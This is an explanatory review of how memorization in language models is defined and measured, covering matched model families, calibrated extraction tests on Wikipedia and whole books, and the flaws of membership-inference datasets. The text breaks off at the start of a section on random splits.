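# Isolating Memorization in Language Models: Matched Model Families and Post-Hoc Detection

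## What memorization is and why a finished model does not reveal its cause

A language model is a neural network trained to predict each next word in a large body of writing, called the corpus. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely. Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, widely repeated facts or the usual wording of a legal notice. Some of it is specific to single documents, and models can reproduce pages of a novel or a private person's phone number exactly. Memorization is the information a model stores about a particular training text beyond what it could predict from the rest of the corpus.

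Researchers have not settled on one definition of memorization. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveys meanings that range from exact reproduction through near-exact copies to the recall of a fact in new words. Under any of these definitions, it is hard to tell whether an output depends on a particular training text or could have come from the rest of training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and then states the answer, a 31-digit number. A model that outputs those digits may have stored them or may have calculated them. The paper therefore distinguishes unintended memorization, which is what a model contains about a specific dataset, from generalization, which is what it contains about the process that produces such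 data.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

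The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In training, the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) show that this follows from cross-entropy (a measure of the gap between two distributions), because the general formula multiplies every other token's term by zero. For "all" the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82, and for "the" it is −ln 0.77 = 0.26. Their sum, 1.08, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the two-token text. A lower NLL means a more probable text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, here e<sup>0.54</sup>, or about 1.7. VIPS's teaching page *Perplexity* gives the usual interpretation that a model with a perplexity of K behaves, on average, as if it were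 choosing among K equally likely tokens.

To test whether a model can reproduce a text, researchers cut the text in two. The first part, the prefix, serves as the prompt, and the second part, the suffix, is the target. If the prefix has *a* tokens and the suffix has *j*, the probability that the model generates exactly that suffix is

$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

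where $z_t$ is the token at position *t*. These products shrink fast. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, work out the case of a 50-token suffix in which every token has probability 0.9. The perplexity is only 1.11, yet the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9<sup>50</sup>, about 0.5%. At 100 tokens it is 0.0027%. Against that scale, some measured values are enormous. Meta's Llama 1 30B, which had *The Great Gatsby* in its training data, gave one suffix from the novel a probability of 35.2%, or roughly one exact copy for every three prompts.

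### One completed sentence, five explanations

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested a partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small model with a public training corpus, by giving it the first 25 tokens of documents it had already seen. For many of them, the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. Software licences were especially common among these matches, with lines such as "Copyright 2013 the original author or authors." If a finished model completes that line word for word, there are several possible causes.

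The simplest explanation is repetition, since the line appears at the top of many source files. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of training text a model emits rises log-linearly with the number of duplicates. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of open models that all saw the same data in the same order. They use "recitation" to mean reproducing a text that has at least six duplicates, and recitation made up most of what Pythia models reproduced.

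But the line is also a template. Once a copyright notice has begun, there are few likely ways to continue it, so a model that has learned the format could complete a notice it had never seen. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction. Their example is a string of code, "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", whose pattern is easy to continue. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, manually examined sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reproduced even though they seemed rare in the corpus. Of these, 54% were templates, 17% followed an inductive pattern such as a run of numbers, and 8% combined frequent patterns by a rule that the prompt made clear. The remaining 21% were variants of other texts, with differences in things like spacing or punctuation. Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from before some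 of these sequences came up could already generate them, so those sequences were not memorized. The finished model alone could not have provided this evidence.

A model may also complete a passage because its training data contained near-duplicates. The 2013 line might occur once in the corpus while the same notice with other years occurs thousands of times. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected sequences that a model completed, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. The researchers searched the corpus for a small random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one. A much stricter filter, which deleted any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced the figure to about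 1%, and more of the remaining completions followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes related work in which models memorize a sequence by combining information from such "fuzzy duplicates".

Whether this counts as memorization depends partly on the definition. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats a near-duplicate of a training text as a training text, because the model has seen the content. By that definition, many of Liu's completions are ordinary memorization and give no reason to distrust reproduction as evidence. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one particular document contributed, since training on its near-duplicates would have produced the same output without it.

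A larger or better model could also explain a high suffix probability, in two ways. In the Pythia family, texts that are neither highly duplicated nor templated rose from 4.49% of the reproduced material in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues inserted the same sequences at the same rate into the continued training of weaker and stronger checkpoints, and the stronger ones memorized longer stretches. So better models store more per exposure, but they also predict unseen text better, and either could produce a high suffix probability.

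The last explanation is that the text came late in training, when few updates remained to overwrite it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on certain texts during only one part of training. The final model had not memorized texts from the first quarter, but it memorized texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. However, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a large fraction of memorization in Pythia happens very early, before basic generalization appears. The two results may be compatible, at least for frequent texts, which a model can learn early and then keep training on. They do show that a memorized text need not have appeared late in training.

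All of these histories can give the suffix a high probability, and several may be at work at once. Repetition, model size and late placement cause memorization, whereas a template lets the model predict the suffix without memorizing it. The completed copyright line does not show which of these histories produced it. Wei and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of large pretrained models generally, where it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it was repeated.

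Comparing a training text with text the model cannot have seen helps show whether the model memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated a published test that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the test succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Success on the Gretzky line alone is therefore weak evidence of memorization. If a training text scores well above comparable unseen texts, that is good evidence that the model memorized it, but it doesn't show whether the number of copies, their position in training or the size of the model was responsible. The comparison is also hard to set up for a licence header, because nearly every similar line is in the training corpus too.

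### Measuring memorization and setting its causes

In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) note that memorization has mostly been a dependent variable, something researchers observe after the fact. They would like to treat it as an independent variable, something the experimenter changes to see what follows. An experimenter can't set memorization directly, but can set a training condition, such as the number of copies of a text or the form of the loss, and then measure how much the model memorized. Zhang and Emami call such a condition "memorization pressure", which distinguishes it from the memorization that results.

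Post-hoc detection is any test for memorization on a model that has finished training. Researchers may try to make the model generate a training text (extraction), or use its behaviour to guess whether a given text was in the corpus (membership inference). These tests need no new training, so they work on models far too expensive for a university to build, including ones whose corpus is secret. But two finished models usually differ in architecture, data and training settings at once, so when they behave differently, these tests can't show which one is the cause.

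A matched model family removes that difficulty. The experimenter trains two or more models with the same architecture, data source and settings, and changes one factor. Huang and colleagues built small families of this kind by continuing to train copies of a single Pythia checkpoint. The control model continued on the original data, and the treatment model continued on the same data with chosen sequences swapped in. The sequences came from internet text published after the corpus was complete, so the control model had no earlier copy of them in its training data. The difference between the models estimates the effect of the insertions. Counterfactual memorization is the gap in performance on a text between models trained with it and models trained without it, averaged over many training runs. The Hubble suite of Wei and colleagues applies the matched-family approach to all of pretraining,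 and Memory Dial keeps the texts fixed and varies the loss function. Each model in a family requires another training run, and because of this added computation, most controlled studies have used models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Why the cause matters

If test questions leak into the training corpus, a model can answer them from memory, and its score overstates how well it will do on new questions. A model that has memorized a person's email address can reveal it to a stranger. A model that has memorized a book may itself be an infringing copy, and US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. The 2025 study of books by Cooper and colleagues found that most models they tested had not memorized most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely. It produced a near-perfect copy when given only the first few words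 of the first chapter.

Memorization is also useful. Zhang and Emami list scripture, standard legal clauses and dosage instructions among the texts that a model should reproduce exactly. A model that retained no facts would also answer questions poorly.

The remedy for memorization depends on its cause. Removing duplicates helps when the cause is repetition, and moving sensitive text to early in training helps when the cause is late placement. If the output was a template, there is no memorized text to remove.

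### The case for studying training

In the June 2026 position paper *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that AI research as a whole relies too much on finished models. They borrow a phrase from film-making, "fix it in post", to describe how developers find an unwanted behaviour and patch it with further training or filters without asking how it arose. They want a science that lets researchers predict a model's properties from its training setup, then intervene during training, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

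*Pythia* (2023) began with the hypothesis that models memorize later data more. Its first test went against this, finding memorized sequences spread evenly through training, as a random (Poisson) process would scatter them. Biderman and colleagues say that later work with finer methods confirmed the original hypothesis. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that although a text's immediate effect on the model is stronger early in training, late texts are favoured because the model forgets them more slowly, as the updates near the end are smaller. Biderman and colleagues also concede that it remains an open question which specific sequences a large model will memorize from a given corpus in a given order.

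Their proposal covers two kinds of work. One follows a single model through its checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. The other varies the conditions across several training runs to see what effect a condition has, and only this kind produces a matched family.

One of the four opposing views the paper answers is that engineering is enough, since experiments, benchmarks and patches keep making systems better. Biderman and colleagues accept this success but say it is local, because without a predictive theory developers cannot foresee failures, and what worked at one scale is a poor guide to the next. This argument is only partly convincing for memorization. A company can stop its model from printing a known book by filtering the output, without learning why the model could print it. But a researcher who wants to know how much of a benchmark score comes from memorization does need to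 know why the model could produce its answers.

Partial laws of neural networks already exist, notably the scaling laws that predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of compute used to train it. Defenders of theory cite these laws in reply to sceptics who say that networks are too complex, or training too random, for general laws. They add that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to handle randomness.

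Others expect AI systems to automate research without humans needing to follow the reasoning. Biderman and colleagues reply that this confuses optimization with understanding and makes the research process a black box. This seems the weakest of the four replies, because an automated system that trained matched models and reported the difference between them would produce the same causal estimate as a human laboratory, and people could check it.

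Some safety researchers prioritize reducing immediate harm because models will be deployed before a theory is ready. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they blame the habit of relying on them for recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safety training. They propose studying training in addition to using these safeguards.

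## Extracting training text from a finished model

To attempt an extraction, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from a text that is, or probably is, in the training data. The researcher prompts the model with the first 50 tokens and compares its continuation with the remaining 50, the suffix. The suffix is usually at least 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 words. In some studies, only an exact match counts, while others allow a few inserted, missing or changed tokens.

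The outcome depends on how the program picks each token. The standard method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. The same prompt then always produces the same output, so each passage gets a single pass or fail, which can be misleading. Suppose a model gives every correct token in a suffix a probability close to 1, except for one token that gets 0.45 while a synonym gets 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the synonym, and the passage counts as a failure. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities would produce the exact suffix almost half the time.

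Probabilistic extraction avoids this problem. The researcher feeds the model the prefix and the true suffix together and computes the suffix's exact probability with the product formula given earlier. Studies of books usually do this under top-40 sampling, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If any suffix token falls outside the top 40, the whole suffix has probability zero.

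The probability also gives the number of attempts that extraction would take. If a suffix has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For small *p*, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/*p* attempts. A suffix with probability 0.001 needs about 3,000.

### Why success on training text proves little

Cooper and colleagues' 2026 paper on extractable memorization starts with a deliberately flawed test. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them word for word. It made an exact copy 70.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for 3,000 entries from after its training data ended. The model was copying from the prompt, but a researcher who had tested only the training entries could have mistaken this for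 memorization.

Asking a model to repeat a text included in the prompt satisfies some published definitions of extraction, though nobody proposes it as a real extraction method. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues noted this problem in a footnote to their 2021 study, the first to extract training text from a large language model, and avoided it by using only short prompts. They still had many false positives, including the numbers from 1 to 100 and repetitions of "I love you".

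Cooper and colleagues used the Gretzky and Brunson quotations from the previous section to test a more serious method, which Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024. A program searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that prompts the model to produce the target text. The score is the length of the target divided by the length of the prompt, and anything above 1 counts as memorization. For Gretzky's 17-token "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt, which gives a score of 1.21. For Brunson's 23-token remark, which the model cannot have seen, they found a 22-token prompt, which gives a score of 1.05.

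This is a single, narrow counterexample. The Brunson prompt contains several words of the remark itself, and a penalty for such overlap could push its score below 1. The researchers also had to change the success criterion, because in 11 of their 16 runs the original code reported success with a prompt that did not make the model generate the target. They instead counted a prompt as successful if it gave the target an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. Schwarzschild and colleagues had tried their method on random strings and on news sentences from after the training cutoff, and it never compressed any. But they ran those checks on Pythia models, not on the models behind their main results, and a news sentence is a poor comparison for a famous quotation. The Brunson example shows that a score above 1 needs a comparison, but not how often the method goes wrong.

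### Calibrating against text the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues propose always making that comparison and using it to set the score threshold. They begin with control texts that the model never trained on. The controls should resemble the candidates (the texts under test) in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score, and must have no near-duplicates in the training data. The researcher then scores the candidates and the controls in the same way.

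Suppose there are *N* controls. For a candidate *s*, the conformal p-value is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator stands for the candidate itself. A small p-value means that almost no control scored as high as the candidate. The researcher chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, α, in advance and claims memorization only if the p-value is at most α. This is equivalent to requiring the candidate to score strictly higher than the *K*th-highest control, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down.

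This example uses 19 controls with made-up scores. The top three are 0.012, 0.004 and 0.0009, and the rest are lower. With α at 10%, *K* is 0.10 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest control score, 0.004. A candidate with a score of 0.2 scores above every control, so its p-value is 1/20, or 5%, and it passes. A candidate with a score of 0.006 has one control above it, so its p-value is 2/20, exactly 10%, and it also passes. A candidate with a score of 0.004 ties with the second control, so its p-value is 3/20 and it fails. With α at 5%, the threshold would be 0.012 and only the first candidate would pass. At 1%, no candidate could pass, however high its score, because the smallest possible p-value with 19 controls is 5%. A 1% test needs at least 99 controls, and a 0.1% test needs at least 999.

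The calculation assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. In the example, a candidate that the model had never trained on would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th. It passes only if it ranks 1st or 2nd, which happens 2 times in 20, so the false-positive rate is 10%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. The "repeat after me" prompt requires no special rule, because copying raises the controls' scores as much as the candidates', and the threshold rises with them.

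The exchangeability assumption can fail in several ways. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low, so the actual false-positive rate is higher than the stated one and the test exaggerates memorization. If some controls were in the training data, perhaps as quotations, the threshold is too high and the test misses memorized texts. The assumption also fails if a researcher tests a passage because the model completed it, since the controls were not selected the same way.

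The stated false-positive rate is an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a stated rate of 0.1%, the true rate for a particular set will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so anyone who tests thousands of unknown texts at 0.1% should expect a few false claims.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

OLMo 2's training corpus is public, so Cooper and colleagues could check which texts were in it. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in the corpus, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens. The results are for the 32-billion-parameter base model, which was not tuned to follow instructions.

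| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above the threshold, minus 0.1% | 2.64% for 50 tokens; 1.06% for 10 | see left |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced control text, which it had never trained on, at about a quarter (24%) of the rate for training text. Without controls, researchers would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The comparison can't show which of the reproduced passages the model predicted without having memorized them. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

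The lower half of the table uses exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding. Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so predictable that a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. For 50-token suffixes, a probability of nine in a million is enough. The longer suffixes therefore reveal more memorization, although the model reproduces far fewer of them. Twelve of the controls contained older text. Removing them raised the 50-token figure at the strictest possible threshold from 0.44% to 3.06%, so a few bad controls can hide most of the memorization that a strict test would otherwise find.

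The date split could bias the comparison, because entries from 2024 may cover newer people and events, which a model trained on data up to 2023 would predict less accurately. That would lower the controls' scores and make memorization look more common than it is. Cooper and colleagues accept that some mismatch can remain no matter how carefully researchers choose the controls.

Calibration also helps in comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model's better prediction of unseen text raises its threshold too. With unrestricted sampling and a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, the calibrated rates for the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, they were 15.78%, 19.82% and 23.22%. Better general prediction is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' whole advantage, although the two largest were nearly equal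 at the lower false-positive rate.

### Whole books, and the gap between memorized and extractable

For a single book there is no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired four books from Books3, a collection in the training data of Llama 3.1, with books by the same authors published after the model's cutoff. They divided each book into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and computed the probability of every suffix under top-40 sampling. They then rounded the highest probability in the later book up to the next power of ten and used it as the threshold for the earlier book.

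The researchers first removed passages from the later books that they had traced to older sources. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the model's training data. The last column below gives the share of the earlier book's characters that fall within a suffix above the threshold, for Llama 3.1 70B.

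| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | One window |

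These thresholds are less extreme than they look. A probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> over 50 tokens is a geometric mean of 0.38 per token, the same as for the most predictable new passage in *The Secret of Secrets*.

This method has no stated false-positive rate. Overlapping windows share most of their text, so they are not exchangeable, and each threshold is set by the single highest score in one control book. A different control book might have set it higher. The controls also cannot match a famous book's presence on the web. Reviews and plot summaries could teach a model the names and events of *The Da Vinci Code* without its sentences, and so raise the probability of some passages. These objections apply less to passages far above the threshold. If a passage must exceed the threshold by five orders of magnitude, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls from 68.5% to 55.6%,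 and the share of *The Hunger Games* falls from 53.3% to 46.4%.

Much of this memorized text would never appear in practice. For a suffix with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, it would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to have a 95% chance of generating it once. At a thousand attempts per second, that is almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the calibrated test and that a fixed method can also produce with near certainty in a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, although 68.5% was memorized. Allowing up to five token edits raised the extractable share to 18.7%.

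How much text can be extracted depends on the method. Beam search, which follows many promising continuations at once, recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, using about as much compute as 20 random samples per prompt. This included 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. A copyright owner worried about what users will see needs the extractable figure. The larger figure is more relevant to what the model's parameters contain, though it is still a lower bound.

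### Completing text after its removal from training

Liu and colleagues use "completion" when a model produces the known second half of a text, and "extraction" only when that text was in the training data. Liu's 2025 slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, use an imaginary author, Paul, to show why it can be hard to decide whether a text was in the training data. Paul prompts a model with the first half of his article, gets back the second half and accuses the developer of training on it. A court orders the developer to hand over ten trillion tokens of training data. Paul then has to decide what would count as finding the article there, since an ordinary text search would miss a copy with small changes.

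The deletion experiment described in the previous section tested how much this matters. It used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Before any deletion, the 1.6-billion-parameter model could reproduce tokens 26 to 50 of 151,598 documents exactly when given the first 25. As many as 40% of a model's completions remained after exact copies were removed from the training data.

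Many of the surviving texts were boilerplate. For example, two came from a genealogy site's pages about the McSweeney and Ragsdale families, and their wording was almost identical apart from the name. Deleting one such page from the corpus leaves all the others.

Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as training text, and they object that Liu and colleagues did not remove them from the sequences they treated as unseen. This is a good answer to the 40% figure, but it is less fair to the strict five-token filter, which must have caught most near-duplicates. The 1% of sequences that remained after that filter were increasingly simple patterns, which a model can predict without having memorized them. The strict filter also removed about 31% of the corpus, so the fall from 40% to 1% does not measure the effect of near-duplicates alone.

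The two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests. Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates and reported no "creative generalization" among the surviving sequences. In slides, Liu still calls completion strong evidence that a text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues objected to defining membership by counting shared runs of tokens, and Cooper and colleagues agree, rejecting exact matching as too brittle.

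A further experiment, by Liu and colleagues, is harder to answer. They took recent texts, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, replacing tokens at random in some and randomly switching the case of letters in others. After a few steps of further training on versions with half the tokens replaced, even a 0.5-billion-parameter model could complete one of the texts exactly. No version contained a long run of the original. If near-duplicates can differ by at most five edits, a version with 25 of its 50 tokens replaced does not count as one, so a calibrated test would flag a text that, by that definition, the model had never seen. Yet the model had assembled information about the text from the damaged copies and stored it. A wider definition of near-duplicate would cover this case, but Cooper and colleagues let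 the researcher choose the limit. In practice, such data would probably come from someone trying to evade detection. The deletion experiment on ordinary web pages produced nothing comparable.

The surviving patterns also show a limit of calibration. If the controls are ordinary Wikipedia prose, a list of Roman numerals will score above nearly all of them, whether or not the model memorized it. The false-positive rate holds on average for passages drawn the same way as the controls, so this list should be compared with other lists instead.

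*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) corrects for predictability without control texts. It divides the suffix's probability after its own prefix by its average probability after randomly chosen prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by", but the name is common enough to be fairly likely after other prefixes too, so the ratio is low. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria labelled memorized had ratios too low to count as memorized. In a small check on 50 sequences, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. The method works for common phrases but would not rule out predictable patterns such as the Roman numerals. "IV, V, VI" is likely after "I, II, III" and unlikely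 after a random prefix, so its ratio would be high even though the model can continue the pattern without having memorized it.

### When extraction fails

A failed extraction is weak evidence that a text was absent from training. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, yet its scores were almost the same as its control's. The model may have retained very little of the book, or it may have retained more than these prompts extracted.

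Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for information of the second kind by following individual sequences through the checkpoints of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two models with public training data. They chose sequences that occurred once and compressed poorly, which excludes simple repetitive text. At each checkpoint they gave the model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64. For some sequences, Pythia was more than 50 edits away at training step 10,000 but came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps, apparently without seeing the text again. Across sequences, the distance moved up and down with no overall trend, so the model recovered texts about as often as it lost them.

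The researchers suspected that the model already held the information at step 10,000 and that later training had only changed the parameters enough to reveal it. To test this, they made 200 copies of the earlier checkpoint, added a little random noise to the parameters of each and kept the output closest to the target sequence. This recovered many of the sequences that the model would later reproduce by itself, but not sequences it had not yet encountered. Duan and colleagues call these hidden memories latent. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered checkpoint at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the choice of token is) did not recover the hidden sequences. The checkpoint did give them a noticeably lower loss than other texts, so a test based on probability could detect some memorization that generation misses.

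It is less certain that a single exposure created these memories. The researchers excluded any sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example, but this would miss the kind of near-duplicate that Liu and colleagues found. Their printed examples include a blog's product disclaimer and an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel, both likely to exist in many versions. The comparison with unseen sequences is also uneven, because the researchers selected only the latent ones for their later success. Still, a small change to the parameters exposed text that hundreds of samples had not, which is good reason to distrust a negative result.

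### From a high score to its cause

A text that clears a well-matched threshold can be classed as memorized, with a known risk of error. Cooper and colleagues describe their test as a form of membership inference that detects only the training texts a model has memorized. Because the test holds the model fixed and varies the text, it works on models that are too expensive to retrain.

For the same reason, extraction can't explain why 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above the threshold and almost none of *Killer Instinct* did, even though both were in Books3. *The Da Vinci Code* is more famous and probably also appeared in the corpus as extra copies and quotations, but the scores can't confirm that this made the difference. They also don't show whether memorizing the novel made Llama better at answering questions about it or changed its behaviour on anything else. To find out, a researcher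 would need a second Llama trained in the same way without the book.

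## Guessing which texts were in the training data

Extraction finds only the training texts that a model can reproduce, which may be a small fraction of them. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in a finished model's training data, even if the model would never generate it. People use it to look for copyrighted books in a secret corpus, to check whether test questions leaked into training and to measure privacy risks. Researchers call these tests attacks because they first developed them to study privacy.

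### Four common scores

An attack gives each text a score and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest score is the average loss per token. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

$$\text{Loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss suggests a member. But easy text also has a low loss, including the repetitions of "I love you" that gave Carlini and colleagues false positives in 2021. Their study also proposed a correction, which divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program:

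$$\text{Zlib}(x) = \frac{\text{Loss}(x)}{\text{compressed size of } x}$$

Repetitive text compresses to very few bytes, so its ratio stays high and it no longer looks like a member.

Min-K% averages the losses of only the *k*% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability, and training on the text raises the probability of such words. Suppose one ten-token text has a probability of 0.37 at every token, and another has 0.9 at eight tokens and 0.01 at two. Both have an average loss of about 1.0. With *k* at 20, the first scores 1.0 and the second 4.6, so the first looks more likely to have been in the training data.

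Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's log-probability using the mean and standard deviation of log-probabilities over the model's predicted distribution at that position. A probability of 0.1 then counts as high where the model spread probability over many tokens, and as low where it gave most of the probability to a different token.

Researchers usually report an attack's success as an AUC, the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member. Suppose two members have losses of 1.8 and 2.4, and two non-members have losses of 2.1 and 2.9. The member has the lower loss in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank non-members as more likely members. Many papers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as the share of members caught by a threshold that wrongly flags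 1% of non-members. Guessing at that false-positive rate would catch 1% of members.

### Datasets that gave the answer away

To measure an AUC, a researcher needs both members (texts that were in the training data) and non-members (texts that were not). With someone else's model, the easy way to get them is to choose texts by date. The WikiMIA dataset, published with Min-K% in 2023, took members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA against LLaMA-30B, and 0.88 against GPT-3 on BookMIA, a similar dataset of book excerpts.

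Pages about 2014 and pages about 2023 differ systematically whether or not any model trained on them, which is called a distribution shift. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured this shift with "blind" classifiers, which see the texts but never the model. Some were bag-of-words classifiers, which learn from part of the dataset which words are more common among members. Others were simple rules, such as one for WikiMIA that predicts a text is a member if every date in it falls before 2023. This rule alone identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published attack.

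| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
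| LAION-MI (images with captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of these wins are by less than one percentage point, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the datasets that were not public. But the size of the win matters little, because a blind classifier should do no better than guessing. When it does better, nobody can tell how much of an attack's success on the same texts came from the model.

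Repairing such datasets afterwards proved hard. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes an attempt with old books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. The researchers, some of whom also wrote the review, chose members and non-members with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. A bag-of-words classifier still reached an AUC of 0.997, because the library had changed the standard wording at the start and end of its files. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.889. Books that went online later contained less old-fashioned spelling, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs. In BookMIA, the presence or absence of contractions like "didn't" helped distinguish members from non-members.

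A narrower time gap helps more. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February 2023, just before the training cutoff of the model OpenLLaMA, with papers from March. The blind AUC fell to 0.534, and the attacks also did little better than guessing. But wording can still differ between papers one month apart. Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month and a computer-vision conference had its deadline.

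### Random splits and near-random results

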